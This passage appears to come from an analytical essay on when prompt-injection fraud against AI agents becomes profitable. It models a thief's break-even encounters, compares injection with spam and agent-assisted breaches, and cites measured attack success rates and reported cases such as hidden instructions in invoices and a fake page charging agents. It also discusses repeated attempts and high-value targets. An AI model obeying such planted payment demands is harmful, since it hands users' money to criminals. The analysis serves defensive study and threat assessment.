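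Reversals can also make a successful attack worth much less than the price charged. Suppose one card payer in ten disputes the $3 charge, and each dispute costs the thief the refund and a $15 fee. He keeps an average of $1.20 per payment. If one in six disputes it, he keeps nothing, and no number of encounters will make the page profitable. The hidden demand for $5,000 through PayPal is at the top of the range. If nine in ten such payments were reversed at no extra cost, the thief would keep an average of $500 per payment.

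The table changes one term at a time and keeps the others at their values in the first example.

| Term | First example | Range | Break-even encounters per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost (F) | $1,000 | $150 to $3,000 | 33,000 to 670,000 |
| Agents with authority (a) | 1% | 25% to 0.1% | 8,900 to 2.2 million |
| Success rate (s) | 15% | 19.6% to 0.1% | 170,000 to 33 million |
| Kept per success (V) | $3 | $500 to $1.20 | 1,300 to 560,000 |

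Doubling a, s or V halves the number of encounters the thief needs. V has the widest plausible range, and a large V is the easiest way for the crime to become profitable with few agents. The fixed cost matters least, and a low success rate is the biggest obstacle because it alone can raise the number of encounters needed to tens of millions.

The thief breaks even after about six encounters if every term takes its most favourable value, and after 2.5 billion if every term takes its least favourable value. The formula therefore can't give a single threshold for all agents, but it can rule out some combinations. For example, a $3 fraud against agents as resistant as Fable 5.1 would need 33 million encounters a month, so almost every user of OpenAI's agents would have to encounter the text if those agents were equally resistant. Against undefended agents, less than 1% as many encounters would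 be enough.

### When an older crime pays better

Breaking even isn't enough if the thief could make more money another way. If his best alternative earns a profit of R a month, injection is worth choosing only when

E > (F + R)/(a × s × V)

Even a full-time job at the US federal minimum wage pays about $1,200 a month. In the first example, a thief who could take such a job would need about 490,000 encounters for the attack to pay better, more than twice the break-even figure.

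Spam is a much less profitable alternative. The campaign Herley analysed earned $0.000008 per email, while each encounter in the first example earns $0.0045 before fixed costs, about 560 times as much. An injection sent by email would match that campaign's earnings if agents read one inbox in 560. If the injection worked on only 0.5% of the agents that could pay, agents would have to read about one inbox in 19. But spam is an old crime that earns little, and criminals now have better options.

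One of those options is using agents to break into companies. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) describes an operation that used Claude, DeepSeek and GLM models to find and steal payment-card records. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one operator carried out more than 100 attacks and got into 27 organisations.

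If 100 attacks took one scan each, the scans cost about $2,500, or less than half a cent per stolen record. Selling the records for only a cent each would bring the operator $6,000, a profit of $3,500. The thief with the $3 page would need a million encounters to match that profit, or 13 million if the records sold for ten cents each. These prices are assumptions, and the operator may have spent far more on labour or failed to sell the records. Successful thefts also get reported more than failed ones. But for someone able to run such an operation, a page that collects $3 at a time probably isn't attractive yet.

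AI can therefore delay mass injection as well as encourage it. If models make it cheaper to break into companies, R rises and injection needs more encounters to become the better choice. Even so, Proofpoint expects more attempts on AI systems as organisations deploy more of them (Tarre, 2026, *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*). Having more agents in use raises the income from injection but does not change the income from older frauds.

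Criminals don't always have to choose between defrauding people and attacking agents, though. The false invoices of October 2026 were addressed to people, with hidden text added for any agent that might read them. Zscaler's fake documentation page also tried to sell its useless key to human programmers, as Mascellino notes. A criminal who already runs a fraud against people keeps the alternative income, so he has to cover only the extra expense of the injection. If he spends $150 on a tool, he needs 33,000 encounters to break even in the first example, while someone starting a new business with $1,000 in costs needs 220,000. The first profitable injections may therefore be additions to ordinary frauds.

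### Success rates that keep changing

The formula treats the success rate as fixed, but developers are trying to lower it. In Anthropic's earlier tests of browser agents, new safeguards cut an automated attacker's success rate on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that even without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time on that model, compared with 31.5% on Opus 4.8. With the protections in Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, although that is too few scenarios to rule out a vulnerability rate of about 2%.

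The improvement from 31.5% to 3.7% reduces a thief's income by a factor of 8.5. If one vendor had seen both this improvement and the eightfold growth that OpenAI reported for its agents, a thief would have earned slightly less from the larger population than from the smaller one.

The average success rate falls more slowly while some people still use older models. If half of a vendor's agents moved from the 31.5% model to the 3.7% model, the average would still be 17.6%. New models aren't always safer. In the same browser tests, Anthropic measured 29.7% on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% on Claude Sonnet 5. A thief's income could therefore vary by a factor of about 30 depending on which of one company's models the agents use.

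Attackers can also raise the success rate by spending more on preparation. Fable 5.1's 0.1% rate comes from a fixed collection of attacks. Anthropic also had Gray Swan test the model with an automated attacker trained on the same 40 coding scenarios it later attacked. That attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts without extra safeguards, and in 2.05% when Anthropic's detectors inspected the text the agent read. Real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 attempts at each scenario, so an ordinary planted page would succeed less often.

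Whether the preparation is worthwhile depends on the value of each success. With a million encounters a month and 1% of agents able to pay, raising the success rate against those agents by one percentage point adds 100 successes a month. These bring in $300 at $3 each, or $30,000 at $300 each. A thief therefore has a strong reason to spend weeks improving his text if he can get large payments, but little reason if he collects small ones.

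Defenders' measurements can become outdated for the same reason. The Decoder reported that Gray Swan's attacks worked on Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. Anthropic's later system card gives a figure of 4.8%, from a version of the test that added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. The two versions also handled blocked requests differently, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

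Failed attacks can also help defenders. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models available only through their developers followed the injection in 5 of 800 trials and explicitly identified it in 201, or about 40 warnings for every success. If even a few users reported those warnings, a page with hundreds of thousands of visits would probably be detected soon. The thief would then have to pay for a new site or text more often, which would raise his monthly fixed cost.

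### A few powerful agents

Criminals may attack some agents long before agents become common, because high spending authority can make up for small numbers. The larger the demand, the fewer agents can usually pay it without approval. Suppose 5% can pay $3 but only 0.1% can pay $300. If the success rate is the same, the larger demand still earns twice as much per encounter. It would earn less only if it cut the number of successful payments more than a hundredfold.

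The October invoices, for about $88,000 each, are an extreme example. Trent reports that the senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target company, wrote mostly to financial controllers and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. Suppose banks or victims recovered nine in ten payments, leaving the thief an average of $8,800. With $1,000 in costs, 1% of agents able to pay and a success rate of 0.5%, he would break even after about 2,300 encounters. With a success rate of 15%, he would need only 76 encounters. He can also raise the share of agents able to pay by choosing companies whose agents are likely to handle invoices.

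A thief with so few targets can try each one repeatedly. According to Anthropic, 15 attempts raised the chance of at least one success from 0.1% to 1.0% on Fable 5.1. The chance within 15 attempts was between 24% and 53% for most of the leading models from other companies, and 9.2% for the most resistant of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Repeated attempts make detection more likely, but a thief hoping for thousands of dollars may accept that risk.

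Agents that trade shares could be attractive targets even if they can't send money to a stranger. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) simulated an attacker who posts false news, such as a report of a chief executive's arrest, in a feed that trading agents read. The post is a lie rather than an instruction, but the costs follow the same pattern. It costs less than a cent to write and can influence every agent on the feed. Each agent made about $16,000 of trades in response, and the paper estimated that an attacker who had traded in advance would make about $10 per agent.

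At that rate, an attacker with $1,000 in fixed costs would break even with 100 agents, and 1,000 agents would earn him $10,000 before costs from a single false news item. The thief with the $3 page would need about 2.2 million encounters to earn as much. The trading attacker also needs no money mules, because he makes the profit in his own account. But he needs capital, and his broker has a record of trades made just before the false news. The estimate comes from a simulation based on past prices, so it is not evidence that anyone could make this profit in a real market.

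Customer-support agents are another small but valuable group. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections meant to extract secrets or run commands mainly targeted these agents, and noted that they may have access to customer data and transaction systems. One successful attack on a support agent could expose many customers who don't use agents, so the number of people with agents would be a poor guide to how many people injection could harm.

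### Signs that a threshold is near

Since the formula can't predict when mass injection will pay, changes in what criminals do may be the best warning. Tool prices could provide an early warning. If a seller raised the rent for an injection tool from $150 a month to $3,000 and kept customers for several months, some of them would probably be making at least that much. An offer to supply the tool for a share of the proceeds would be stronger evidence, because the seller would earn nothing unless the attacks worked.

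Repeated campaigns by the same operator would be stronger evidence. The fraudster behind the ten websites Zscaler found was apparently still trying different prices. If he replaced the sites after losing them and settled on one price, he would probably have learned what agents pay. Steady payments of about 0.0012 ether, the amount charged by the $3 page, would be direct evidence of income, although some could come from human programmers rather than agents.

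Another sign would be fraud that could fool only agents, unlike the October invoices and Zscaler's page, which could also fool people. If criminals began paying for such pages or emails, they would presumably expect the money taken through agents alone to cover the cost.

Insurance claims would be more reliable but slower. An insurer has a reason to investigate a loss before paying, so several confirmed claims involving the same kind of agent would show that attackers can get large sums. Claims would be much less useful for detecting $3 frauds, because hardly anyone insures against such a small loss. The earliest reliable sign of those frauds would probably be a rise in disputed card payments made by cardholders' agents.
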